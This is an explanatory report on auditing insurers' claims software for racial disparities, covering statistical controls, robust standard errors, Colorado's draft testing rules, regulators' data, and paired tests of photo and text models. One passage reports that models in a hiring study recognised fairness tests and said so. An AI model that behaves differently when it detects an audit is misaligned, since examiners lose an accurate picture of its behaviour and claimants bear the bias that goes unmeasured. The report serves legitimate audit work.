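Suppose every driver's bumper costs $2,000 to fix, and the insurer pays $200 for each point of a severity score that its software assigns to a photo of the damage. The software gives white drivers' photos an average score of 10 and Black drivers' photos an average of 9, because of differences in the background. Black drivers receive $200 less on average. An analyst who adjusts for severity by comparing drivers with the same score finds no gap in payment. She would find no gap however badly the software scored Black drivers' photos, because the score determines the payment.

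The insurer could present that result in good faith, because adjusting for damage seems reasonable and its severity score may well be the only measure of damage available for every claim. But the audit is testing the score itself, and the $200 gap returns if the analyst adjusts for the invoice instead.

A useful rule is to leave out anything that the insurer's software or staff produced after the claim arrived:

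| Possible control | Should she adjust for it? |
|---|---|
| Deductible, policy limit, type of cover | Yes, because the customer and insurer agreed on them before the loss |
| Cause of loss, from the claimant's own report | Yes |
| Make, age and mileage of the car | Report the gap with and without it |
| ZIP code | Not when the benchmark is an invoice, which already includes local prices |
| Software's severity score, condition rating or estimate of roof age | No |
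| Fraud score, or the route that triage chose | No |

The car's age belongs in the middle of the table because it can explain a gap without justifying it. If the software undervalues claims on old cars and Black claimants are more likely to own them, adjusting for the car's age will shrink the racial gap, perhaps to nothing. The software is then probably not reacting to race itself, but the insurer may still have paid owners of old cars less than it owed them.

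Insurers are right that an examiner can also adjust for too little. If one group's cars suffer heavier damage, unadjusted average payments will differ for a legitimate reason. Comparing the ratio of estimate to invoice removes most of this problem and is better than using a long list of controls.

### A worked example

An examiner has invoices for 10,000 car claims, 2,000 from Black claimants and 8,000 from white claimants. First estimates average 90% of repair cost for Black claimants and 94% for white claimants. The standard deviation in both groups is 25 percentage points, so individual estimates are often far too high or too low.

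The standard error measures how much the gap between the two averages would vary by luck from one batch of claims to another:

- 25² ÷ 2,000 = 0.3125
- 25² ÷ 8,000 = 0.0781
- √(0.3125 + 0.0781) = 0.625 points

Dividing the four-point gap by 0.625 gives z = 6.4. A z above about 2 usually suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation, and chance alone would produce a z this large less than once in a billion tries. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 2.8 to 5.2 points.

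Next she calculates the gap in dollars. On a $5,000 repair, a gap of four percentage points is $200, or $400,000 across 2,000 Black claimants. The repair cost is realistic, since Martinez (2026) reports that the average auto repair in 2025 cost between $4,500 and $5,000. The $400,000 is the gap in first estimates, and later supplements could reduce the actual loss. If they closed half of the gap, claimants would lose $200,000, plus the effort of requesting supplements.

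Reading individual files would not have revealed this disparity. If the ratios follow a bell curve, and one Black and one white claimant are picked at random, the Black claimant has the lower ratio about 55% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected with no disparity.

The z score makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the software estimates 96% of repair cost on newer cars and 76% on old ones, whoever owns them, and that 30% of Black claimants and 10% of white claimants have old cars. The averages are then 0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 76 = 90% and 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 76 = 94%, the same gap even though the software doesn't respond to race. If the examiner estimated race with BIFSG, errors in those estimates could also have widened or narrowed the gap, and the standard error doesn't account for them.

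White claimants' first estimates were also low, by 6%, or $300 each, which totals $2.4 million across 8,000 people. Some shortfall is normal because shops find hidden damage, but if the insurer does not cover it in supplements, it owes the white claimants money too.

### Colorado's draft thresholds

Whether four points is too much depends on the rule. Colorado has come close to writing one, though only for life insurance. *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, a September 2023 draft regulation from the Colorado Division of Insurance, would require life insurers that use external consumer data to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, then test both whom they approve and what they charge.

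The insurer would use a regression to compare Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander applicants with white ones. It could adjust only for policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use. This avoids the problem with the severity score because none of these factors is the insurer's own rating of the applicant.

The test then has up to three steps:

1. If the difference has a p-value of .05 or more, meaning that chance could easily have produced it, the insurer stops.
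2. If the difference is significant but smaller than 5 percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in premium per $1,000 of cover, the insurer also stops.
3. If the difference is larger, the insurer runs two more regressions with all its variables, one with race and one without. If the coefficient on any external variable differs between them, the insurer must treat that variable, and the model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

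The test would end at step two for the car claims above. The gap is highly statistically significant, but it is only four points, or 4.3% of the average first estimate. The insurer would pass without having to look for the variable responsible, and the $400,000 gap would remain.

A cutoff is useful because it keeps examiners from spending months on gaps too small to matter. With a million claims in the same proportions, a gap of 0.2 points, or $10 on a $5,000 repair, would be statistically significant. But a five-point cutoff is very lenient for claims, since 5% of a $20,000 roof is $1,000 that the insurer owes.

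Measuring gaps in percentage points works even worse for rare outcomes. If an insurer refers 2% of white claimants and 6% of Black claimants to its fraud investigators, Black claimants are three times as likely to be referred, but the four-point difference is under the cutoff.

The significance step creates a different problem for small insurers. With 100 Black and 400 white claimants and the same spread of estimates, the standard error is 2.8 points. A five-point gap then has a z of only 1.8, so the insurer could stop at step one. But the third step is too strict. Adding race to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients a little, and the draft sets no minimum change, so almost any external variable that reached this step would fail.

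The draft has not become a rule. In October 2023 the American Academy of Actuaries (2023) wrote to support the state's aim and gave its own views on how to design the tests. The life insurers' trade group, ACLI, presented an alternative draft on June 17, 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). By September 2025 the division had not updated its 2023 draft, and the law firm Debevoise thought it unclear whether the state would go ahead with prescribed methods such as BIFSG, which the firm criticised for a significant error rate (*Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers*, 2025).

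The Colorado Division of Insurance has also softened its position. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the division excused life insurers from describing tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports but expected descriptions after that. According to ResourcePro, the June 2026 version drops that deadline.

Colorado may take a long time to address claims. The Colorado Division of Insurance planned separate meetings for different practices, including claims management, and started with life underwriting in February 2022 (*Stakeholder Engagement on Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices*). Connecticut could address claims sooner if it adopts the ongoing testing of claims AI that Rodriguez reported in December, but it would still have to decide how large a gap in payments between groups counts as a failure.

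### Why ordinary standard errors fail for algorithms

The standard error in the worked example allowed each group its own spread. Regression software assumes by default that all groups have the same spread, and Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that this default is wrong for auditing algorithms.

An ordinary regression treats whatever it cannot explain as random noise, equally large everywhere and unrelated to the factors in the model. A pricing algorithm has no such noise, because it gives the same driver the same quote every time. The unexplained part comes from features of the algorithm that the auditor's simpler model leaves out, such as a surcharge for certain territories. If those territories are also where minority drivers live, the unexplained part is larger or smaller for them than for everyone else.

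The two formulas for the variance of the estimates, whose square roots are the standard errors, are:

- ordinary: σ² (XᵀX)⁻¹
- robust: (XᵀX)⁻¹ [Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ rᵢ² ÷ (1 − hᵢ)²] (XᵀX)⁻¹

X is the table of factors in the audit, xᵢ is the row for one driver, and rᵢ is the regression's error in predicting that driver's price. The ordinary formula averages the squared errors into a single figure, σ², while the robust formula uses each driver's own squared error. The term hᵢ measures how unusual the driver's factors are, and corrects for the regression's tendency to fit unusual cases too closely. This version is called HC3, and common statistical packages can calculate it.

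The difference between the ordinary and robust standard errors matters when the software's valuations vary more for one group. Suppose the standard deviation of the ratio is 35 points for Black claimants and 22 for white claimants, perhaps because more of the Black claimants have old cars. For the 10,000 claims, the ordinary standard error is 0.63 points and the robust one is about 0.82, so a four-point gap is significant either way. With 200 Black and 800 white claimants, the same gap gives z = 2.0 under the ordinary formula and 1.5 under the robust one, so an examiner using the ordinary formula would report a finding that the data don't support.

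Huang and Hooker tested their argument on 31,382 quotes that ProPublica and Consumer Reports had collected, one from each of 34 auto insurers in Illinois for each of 923 ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only her ZIP code changed.

They first tested whether she would pay more in ZIP codes where most residents are not white, after adjusting for the state's figures on local insurance losses and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. She would pay $34 to $158 more a year at all 34 companies. The robust standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, so the ordinary formula overstated the uncertainty for some insurers and understated it for others. The gaps were so large that both formulas led to the same conclusions.

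It made all the difference in their test for proxies, which resembles Colorado's third step. They ran one regression without the ZIP code's racial make-up and another with it, and measured how far the coefficient on local losses moved. If it moves, the losses were partly standing in for race. To tell whether the movement is more than chance, an auditor needs the variance of the difference between two estimates, A and B:

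Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Huang and Hooker say that standard practice leaves out the last term, as if the two estimates came from separate data. Both come from the same quotes, so they rise and fall together and the term is large. Including it cut the standard error by 92% on average. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient moved by 12.5%, and the z-statistic rose from 1.3 to 15.7.

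| Illinois insurers flagged, out of 34 | Usual formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices in majority-minority ZIP codes | 34 | 34 |
| Local losses stand in for race, statistically significant | 0 | 34 |
| Same, and the coefficient moves by more than 10% | 0 | 16 |

Huang and Hooker chose the 10% minimum themselves. It supplies a threshold missing from Colorado's draft, under which any change would count, but another auditor could defend 5% or 15% and flag a different number of companies.

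The result is better evidence about the formula than about the 16 insurers. The state's loss figures were the only candidate proxy in the public data, and the companies do not necessarily use them to set prices. The figures also covered 2012 to 2014, while the quotes dated from 2017. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, had already objected that average losses in an area are a poor measure of any one company's risk. Huang and Hooker use the data to illustrate their method and draw no conclusions about intent.

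The explanation for the proxy test is also a little too narrow. Two regressions on the same payments share data whether a machine or an adjuster set them, so an examiner needs the corrected formula for human decisions as well.

### From prices to claims

A fixed image model resembles a pricing algorithm because the same photo normally produces the same estimate. Final payments are different because adjusters and claimants negotiate them. The robust standard error is valid for both, so an examiner can use it throughout without determining which kind of figure she has.

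Huang and Hooker's list of legitimate factors needs replacing for claims, because local losses have no bearing on what an insurer owes for a damaged bumper. The legitimate factors are the cost of the repair and the terms of the policy.

Huang and Hooker's most useful idea for claims is to change what the insurer has to prove. In a normal significance test, the auditor presumes that the insurer is fair until the data show otherwise, which favors insurers with little data. Huang and Hooker instead use equivalence testing, which drug regulators developed to check that a generic medicine works like the original. The auditor sets a tolerance in advance and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The insurer passes if the whole interval is inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the auditor collects more data.

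In the worked example, the 90% interval for the gap runs from 2.97 to 5.03 points. With a tolerance of five points, the result for the insurer that passed Colorado's test would be inconclusive, because the interval extends slightly above five. The insurer would fail if the tolerance were two points, or $100 on a $5,000 repair.

Small insurers could object that they would have to prove they are fair with data they don't have. The number of claims they would need depends mostly on the size of their true gap. By Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula, an insurer with a true gap of four points would need about 24,000 claims for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under five points, while an insurer with a true gap of one point would need about 1,500.

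Some tolerances from pricing or employment law don't make sense in claims. Huang and Hooker can use the familiar 0.80 ratio because they also apply the 5% limit, and an insurer has to meet both. In the worked example, the ratio alone would let the insurer estimate Black claimants' repairs at 75% of cost and white claimants' at 94%, a difference of about $940 on a $5,000 repair.

### What regulators already collect

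The Market Conduct Annual Statement that insurers file with the states includes several of the outcomes above. For claims in 2026, the NAIC's *Market Conduct Annual Statement Property & Casualty Homeowner Data Call & Definitions* (2025) requires home insurers to report how many claims they closed with and without payment, how long the claims took, and how many lawsuits they faced. They must also name the vendors whose data and algorithms they use to settle claims digitally. The filing is due on April 30, 2027.

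Since the 2023 data year, insurers have also had to separate digital claims from the rest, according to NAIC (2024) training slides. A claim counts as digital if software handled all of it and the claimant accepted the result without adjustment. If a person had to step in, it counts as a hybrid claim. The NAIC's *Private Passenger Auto Data Call & Definitions* (2026) includes the same split for collision and other vehicle damage.

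These definitions can make the software look better than it is. Suppose 10,000 claims start out digital and 1,500 of the claimants reject the offer and get an adjuster. The insurer reports 8,500 digital claims, none of them disputed. Auditors can look for the 1,500 rejected offers among the hybrid claims, though in practice some hybrids will be claims that the insurer itself passed to an adjuster.

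The measures of delay have a similar weakness. When an insurer reopens a home claim to pay a supplement, it counts the supplement as a new claim and measures the delay from the date of the request. If a homeowner gets a low payment on day 10, asks for more on day 60 and receives it on day 75, the insurer records two claims, one that took 10 days and one that took 15. An examiner measuring days to pay should count from the first report to the last payment.

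The statement also includes the median wait, which hides long delays for a few people. If fraud referrals add six weeks to 5% of white claimants' cases and 10% of Black claimants', the average waits differ by about two days, but the medians hardly differ. For comparison, customers in J.D. Power's 2026 study of home claims waited 40.7 days on average for their final payment, according to Insurance Journal.

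The home statement has no payment amounts, repair costs or information about race, so nobody can use it to calculate the gap in the worked example. But it can help a department choose which insurer to examine. An insurer with an unusual share of hybrid claims or claims closed without payment would be a sensible place to start. Claims closed without payment include those where the insurer valued the loss below the deductible.

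Regulators are also collecting home insurance data by ZIP code. The NAIC's *2026 Homeowners Market Data Call* (2026) covers claims and losses by peril, such as hail or fire, for policy years 2018 to 2025. An analyst could match these figures to census data and look for neighbourhoods where insurers pay less per hail claim. But she could not tell whether insurers had undervalued the damage or the roofs were simply smaller, and ZIP code averages cannot show whether Black claimants are paid less than their white neighbours.

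The NAIC plans to publish a report on the data in early 2027, after taking public comments, according to Carrier Management (2026). It is unclear how much detail the public will see. In July, the consumer group Public Citizen asked all 56 state and territorial commissioners whether they would release results by ZIP code, and only 18 answered its questions (*Insurance Commissioner Survey Report 2026*, 2026).

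State legislators are trying to standardise the annual statement as well. NCOIL's *Market Conduct Annual Statement Act* (2025), a model law that binds only states that enact it, would make its procedures the only way to collect and share the statement's data. The act does not appear to limit what examiners can demand in an examination. They will still need to demand the claim-by-claim estimates and invoices a pay comparison depends on, because neither the home statement nor the ZIP code data includes them.

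## Testing the same damage in different settings

Comparing real payments can show that Black drivers receive less than white drivers for similar repairs, but the cars, photos and body shops differ too. In a paired test, the examiner removes those differences by submitting two claims that are alike except for one cue and comparing the results. If software estimates $1,500 to repair a crushed bumper photographed in front of a tidy garage and $1,440 for the same bumper in front of a boarded-up shop, the $60 difference comes from the setting or from chance.

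The examiner does not need to know anyone's race, because she decides what each claim contains. Paired tests can also cover traits that names and addresses don't reveal. In their review of paired tests in housing, Freiberg and Squires mention studies of disability and sexual orientation.

### From housing tests to claims software

Fair-housing groups used this method on home insurers in the 1990s. The National Fair Housing Alliance had callers whose race could be identified from their voice and speech ask insurers about cover. According to BankersOnline's *Fair Lending*, its testers reported that some companies quoted higher rates because of the caller's race. Los Angeles Times' *Allstate, Nationwide Mutual Accused of Discrimination* (1994) covered the complaints that followed an investigation in Chicago, Atlanta, Milwaukee and Louisville. Allstate and Nationwide both said their policies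 forbade discrimination. By 1997 Allstate, Nationwide and State Farm had all settled. The federal housing department (HUD) said the three insured close to 40% of the home market and that Nationwide would change its eligibility guidelines.

*Testing for Discrimination in Home Insurance* (Galster, Wissoker and Zimmermann, 2001) found much less evidence of discrimination. It compared the quotes that agents in New York City and Phoenix gave to first-time buyers in mostly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods and in similar white ones. Only one of ten key measures showed a statistically significant difference consistent with discrimination. Ten tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so one positive result is weak evidence. Both findings could still be right, because the Alliance investigated particular companies in other cities.

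These tests dealt with the sale of insurance, but the method also suits photo claims. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, distinguish in-person audits from correspondence audits, which researchers usually conduct over the internet. In a correspondence audit, the tester controls everything the other side receives, so there is no actor who might behave differently on the second visit.

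Researchers have applied the approach to language models. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-4 steered homeseekers to different places depending on their race. When nobody mentioned race, its suggestions were closest to those it gave white people.

### Running the test

The examiner can follow these steps:

1. Choose a cue with no bearing on the loss, such as the street behind a parked car, and write down which outputs she will compare.
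2. Collect damaged cars and many examples of each setting. With only one tidy driveway and one run-down driveway, the result might depend on something peculiar to one of them.
3. Make the pairs, giving every car both settings.
4. Submit the two halves as separate claims, in random order, with the same car details, policy and statement.
5. Submit each half several times if the software's answers vary.
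6. Record the estimate, the parts list, the fraud score, the route the claim takes and the model version.
7. Compare the two halves of each pair.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In one part of the hiring test in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Black names happened to appear on weaker applications. The models seemed to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the gap shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared names on the same applications. An examiner who put run-down streets mostly behind older cars would make the same mistake, confusing the effect of the car's age with the effect of the street.

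For each pair, the examiner divides the estimate in the run-down setting by the estimate in the tidy one and takes the natural logarithm. For the bumper, the result is ln(1,440 ÷ 1,500) = −0.041, which means the estimate was about 4% lower in the run-down setting. This measure treats a $50 drop on a $500 repair the same as a $500 drop on a $5,000 repair.

Suppose the mean log ratio over 200 pairs is −0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10 ÷ √200 = 0.0071, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.034 to −0.006. The run-down setting lowers estimates by about 2%, and the true figure is probably between 0.6% and 3.3%.

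An average of −2% could mean that every estimate fell slightly, or that 190 estimates stayed the same and ten fell by a third because the software chose to repair a bumper instead of replacing it. The examiner should therefore also report the share of decisions that changed, including whether to repair or replace a part, declare a total loss, or refer a claim for suspected fraud. If an estimate falls to zero, she counts it as a changed decision, because zero has no logarithm.

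Suppose the software flags 14 of the 200 claims for fraud only in the run-down setting and 4 only in the tidy one. The setting changed 18 decisions, or 9%, and the referral rate was five percentage points higher in the run-down setting. If the setting had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time.

Software can also change its answer when the claim stays the same. When Priest scored 1,000 identical texts again, one system chose a different remedy 2.5% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites audits of emergency triage in which between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model, changed when auditors swapped the patient's gender. Without knowing how often the same models change their answers on identical files, nobody can tell how many of those changes are due to gender.

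### A necklace in four settings

The closest published experiment to a claims test used jewellery. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, photographed a necklace that had cost $2.43 in four settings. A woman wore it with a blazer against a wood-panelled wall, at a party, and with a flannel shirt in a recycling yard. The fourth photo showed the necklace laid flat with nobody in the picture. Four models estimated its price from each photo about ten times in July 2026:

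| Model | Formal, relative to flat | Party, relative to flat | Yard, relative to flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

This applies most directly to theft claims. A renter whose necklace is stolen may have no better proof of ownership than a photo of herself wearing it. The cost of repairing a dented bumper depends on parts and labour, so the photo's setting could matter much less in that kind of claim.

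Even when the necklace lay flat, all four models priced it at 8 to 19 times what Lee had paid. Kimi K3's estimate for the formal photo was 43 times the receipt price, but the formal setting accounts for a factor of only 2.3. An examiner who wants to isolate the effect of a cue should therefore compare each setting with a neutral version, because a comparison with the true cost would also include the model's general overpricing.

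Lee also showed some models two photos in the same conversation. In that setup, Claude Fable 5 priced the necklace in the formal photo at 1.5 times its price in the yard photo, compared with 3.3 times in separate sessions. Claims software normally values one claim at a time, so an examiner should submit the two claims in a test pair separately.

When Lee described the settings in words, without any photo, all six models tested this way gave prices 2.2 to 3.9 times as high for the formal setting as for the yard. Removing a cue about the setting from a claimant's photo may therefore achieve little if her written statement contains the same cue.

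The photos differed in clothing, lighting, background and pose at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Lee recommends changing only the clothing next time, using more objects and wearers, and running at least 30 sessions for each combination.

### Ways to make a pair

| Method | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph one car in two places | Real photos of identical damage | The light and camera angle change too |
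| Edit the background | Many pairs in a day | Editing leaves traces and can alter the dent |
| Crop out the background | Cheap, and the damage is real | It doesn't show which settings cost claimants money |
| Swap the name or dialect in the statement | Close control of the text | Rewriting can change facts, and names are a weak signal |

**Photographing one car in two places** is the most realistic method. But a shallow dent shows up mainly as a distorted reflection, so moving the car from open sky into shade can make the dent look smaller. The examiner can use the same camera, height and distance, and choose an overcast day. She should also return to the first place and photograph the car again. The difference between the two estimates from that place measures how much light and camera position alone change the result.

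A body shop or salvage yard could supply 200 damaged cars, but moving them is expensive. A movable backdrop could replace some of the driving. Houses can't be moved, so for the man with the stained bedroom ceiling, she could photograph the same stain above two different sets of furniture.

Editing the background is much cheaper. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports 5,079 attempted photo edits, of which 4,396 succeeded. The job took 17 hours and cost 643 yuan, or roughly $90.

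Changing the setting of a photo can strongly affect a model's choices. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make photos of products, houses, hotels and job candidates more appealing while keeping the subject the same. Simple edits to features such as background and lighting raised the probability that a model would choose a picture by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. The edits were meant to flatter, so an audit that used realistic streets would probably find smaller effects. Cherep and colleagues also acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance can be unclear.

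Editing the setting in a photo may accidentally change the dent. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the object to be changed and checks that the edits stay mostly inside the outline. A claims examiner can instead outline the car and check that nothing inside the outline has changed, or paste the original car back into the edited photo.

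Even careful photo edits can change more than intended. The face edits in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* showed the intended race and gender 97.9% of the time, but the researchers warn that some may also have changed a person's apparent age, expression or collar.

Editing traces are a separate problem because an insurer that screens photos for manipulation may give an edited photo a high fraud score whatever street it shows. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a partial solution, which is to run the unaltered pictures through the same image model so that both sides carry similar traces. The examiner should also give both files the same metadata, such as the time and phone model, and submit the original photo as a third version. Comparing the original with the copy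 run through the editor measures how much editing alone lowers the estimate. That effect could be larger than the street's, for example 3% compared with 2%.

If the manipulation detector gives both photos in a pair the highest possible fraud score, the test can't show whether the street in the background raises the score, even when the editing traces match. To test fraud scores, the examiner should use real photos or have the insurer switch off the detector during the test.

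The choice of image editor may matter less than these problems. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) compared two capable editors and found little difference in the results for one model. The choice of tool mattered more with text. In one system that Priest tested, the choice between two rewriting models explained 47% of the variation between versions of the complaint, while consistent effects of the writer's apparent background explained about 1.6%. An examiner should repeat part of any test with a second tool.

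**Cropping** compares the estimate for the full photo with the estimate for a version without the background. It can show that the setting affects the estimate, but not whether a poor street lowers it more than a rich one. Because software shrinks photos to a fixed size, a cropped photo also shows the dent in more detail, which can change the estimate by itself. Covering the background in grey keeps the dent the same size, but makes the photo unlike anything in the training data.

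Swapping names or dialect is the easiest way to test a written statement. The examiner needs several names for each group, because one unusual name can distort the result. Rewriting a whole statement is riskier because it can change the facts. Priest had two other models check rewritten complaints for factual changes that could affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and the other 11.7%, so an examiner should have people compare at least a sample with the originals. For phone claims, speakers with different accents can read the same script.

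### How many pairs she needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here *d* is the difference in log estimates she wants to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a 2% difference and a standard deviation of 0.10, she needs 7.84 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0004 = 196 pairs.

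Without pairs, an auditor would compare claims from different people, whose damage ranges from scratches to near write-offs. If the logs of the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8, detecting a 2% difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 ÷ 0.0004, or about 25,000 claims in each group.

The 0.10 is an assumption, so the examiner should start with a pilot of perhaps 30 pairs to measure the actual value. If it is 0.20, she needs 784 pairs. Testing decisions usually takes more pairs than testing dollar amounts. If the setting changes the fraud referral decision in 6% of pairs, detecting a net rise of two percentage points takes about 1,170 pairs.

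Generative models can give different answers to the same input. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. But *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which a large model produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs at that setting. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the success rates of AI agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten identical runs. The examiner should use the insurer's temperature setting and run each photo through the model more than once.

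Suppose that the variance of the paired differences, 0.10² = 0.01, has two sources. Differences between cars in how much the setting matters contribute 0.0036, and randomness in the two runs contributes 0.0064. Averaging several runs of each photo reduces only the randomness:

| Runs per photo | Pairs needed | Total submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 392 |
| 2 | 134 | 536 |
| 5 | 96 | 960 |
| 10 | 84 | 1,680 |

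Repeat runs are worthwhile when cars are expensive and submissions are cheap, but ten runs of 20 cars provide less evidence than one run of 200 cars. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating repeat runs as independent produces unreliable p-values. In this example, doing so would give a standard error of 0.007 for 20 cars instead of the correct 0.015, so a 2% gap would seem to have a z of 2.8 instead of 1.4. The examiner should average the runs for each photo before calculating anything else.

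### Testing many cues and combinations of traits

As with comparisons of payments, testing many cues produces false alarms. Testing eight cues on three outputs takes 24 tests, so the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 71% even if no cue has any effect.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings. The examiner ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests. Suppose she tests ten cues and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.041. The limits for those ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so she keeps the first four. She drops the fifth, although 0.041 would be significant if it were the only test.

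The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It sets the significance threshold for every cue at 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005, and only two cues meet it. This method is more suitable when a finding leads directly to a penalty, but it raises the required sample from 196 pairs to about 333. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 36 comparisons of applicants by race and gender, and none remained significant.

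Traits can also have a larger effect together than separately. To test two cues, the examiner makes four versions of each photo. Suppose the average estimates are:

| | Tidy street | Run-down street |
|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned hand in the photo | $1,000 | $985 |
| Dark-skinned hand in the photo | $990 | $930 |

The hand alone lowers the estimate by $10 and the street alone by $15, but together they lower it by $70. An examiner who tested each cue separately would miss the extra $45. Detecting a combined effect takes more data because it requires comparing two differences. If those differences vary independently, finding an extra 2% takes about 392 cars, with four photographed or edited versions of each.

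Bias can depend on a combination of traits, such as race and gender. The face-editing benchmark has ten versions of each person, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. When models chose which of two versions looked likely to earn more, they often ranked Black women below nearly every other group. But combining traits doesn't always make bias worse. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found no significant difference in bias according to how many traits a question combined.

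The palliative care study is also useful for testing text outputs, such as claim summaries. Graders judged whether a model's answers to two versions of a question should differ and whether the answers showed bias, but some graders found significantly more bias than others. An examiner who compares summaries should use several graders and not tell them which claimant is which.

### Checking that the test can find a problem

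The examiner needs some pairs in which the estimate should change, such as the same door before and after a second dent. Otherwise, software that returned $1,000 for every dent would pass the test. *InsClaimBench* uses 3,405 pairs of claim files that differ in selected facts to measure whether judgments change when they should and stay the same when they should. Even when the models tested had judged part of the original claim correctly, they failed to make 29% to 40% of the required changes.

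The examiner can check her statistics by reducing one side's estimates by 2% in a copy of the data and seeing whether her analysis finds a gap of about 2%. When *The Audit Decides the Verdict* added a gap of 0.50 to its rankings, the analysis measured 0.48. It measured an added gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero, so finding no significant gap in that test would not have ruled out a small bias.

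The result also has to be precise enough to clear the insurer. With 196 pairs, a standard deviation of 0.10 and an average difference of zero, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.2% to +1.2%, which passes an equivalence test with a tolerance of 2%.

Models may also behave differently if they detect a test. In the same hiring study, models given one application under four names described 89% of the requests as fairness tests without being asked. They never did this when given a single application. This is another reason to submit ordinary-looking claims one at a time.

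### Getting access to the software

The best place to run a paired test is the insurer's own test environment, a copy of the claims system that doesn't pay claims. It can include the fraud model, the insurer's prompts and any rules that adjust the estimate. The insurer can also switch off the check for duplicate photos, which might otherwise flag the second photo in a pair because it resembles the first.

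A test environment may differ from the live system, accidentally or deliberately. The examiner can check by submitting 50 past claims to the test environment and comparing the results with the first estimates on file. If the model version and settings are the same, the figures should nearly match.

A vendor's interface is simpler, and one test could cover software that many insurers use. But that test doesn't show what each insurer does with the output. For example, a vendor's tool could return $1,400 in both settings, and the insurer could then blend in past payments from the postal code and offer two different amounts.

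Undercover claims would test the whole process, including adjusters and delays, but they are much harder to justify than the Alliance's phone calls, whose testers only asked about cover. Filing a claim for a loss that never happened is generally a crime, so a department would need clear legal authority and probably an agreement with prosecutors. It would also need active insurance policies, a way to return payments, and a way to delete the false claims to keep them out of the loss history of a real car or house. For most examinations, the test environment is enough, and reviewing real files can reveal delays.

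Outsiders have fewer options for testing claims valuation, because a claim requires a policy and a loss. Anyone can request a quote on an insurer's website, which is how Consumer Federation of America (2018) compared car insurance prices from six large insurers in ten cities. In its 2026 report, the Consumer Federation of America asked commissioners to make insurers test their underwriting and rating models, but not their claims models.

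### What a paired test misses

A paired test measures how software responds to a cue, not how much claimants lose. The National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) makes a similar point about housing tests, which can't measure the impact of discrimination on people in the market. If a run-down street lowers estimates by 2%, the average loss on a $5,000 repair is $100. To find the total loss, the examiner also has to check how often such streets appear in a random sample of real claim photos. If they appear in 8% of an insurer's 40,000 annual claims, the total is $320,000 a year.

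*Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015) examines whether paired tests find too little discrimination, a question on which housing researchers disagree. A test of claims valuation could find too little if an examiner takes every photo with a tripod and a new phone, because some claimants send dark, blurry pictures. She should include photos taken with old phones and in poorly lit car parks.

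The test also can't detect a cue that nobody varied. An examiner might test streets, hands and furniture while the software responds to a parking permit on the windscreen. She can reduce this risk by listing what appears more often in photos from the groups that receive less. But an AI agent that reads the whole customer file might still respond to an old phone transcript that the test claims don't contain.

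A larger gap is that the test misses errors caused by poor training coverage, because both photos in a pair show the same car. Suppose the software was trained on few photos of rusty, fifteen-year-old doors and estimates a $2,000 repair at $1,500 both in front of the tidy garage and in front of the boarded-up shop. The ratio of the two estimates is 1, so the software passes, although the owner is $500 short in both settings. The examiner would find the shortfall by comparing the estimates with the repair invoice.

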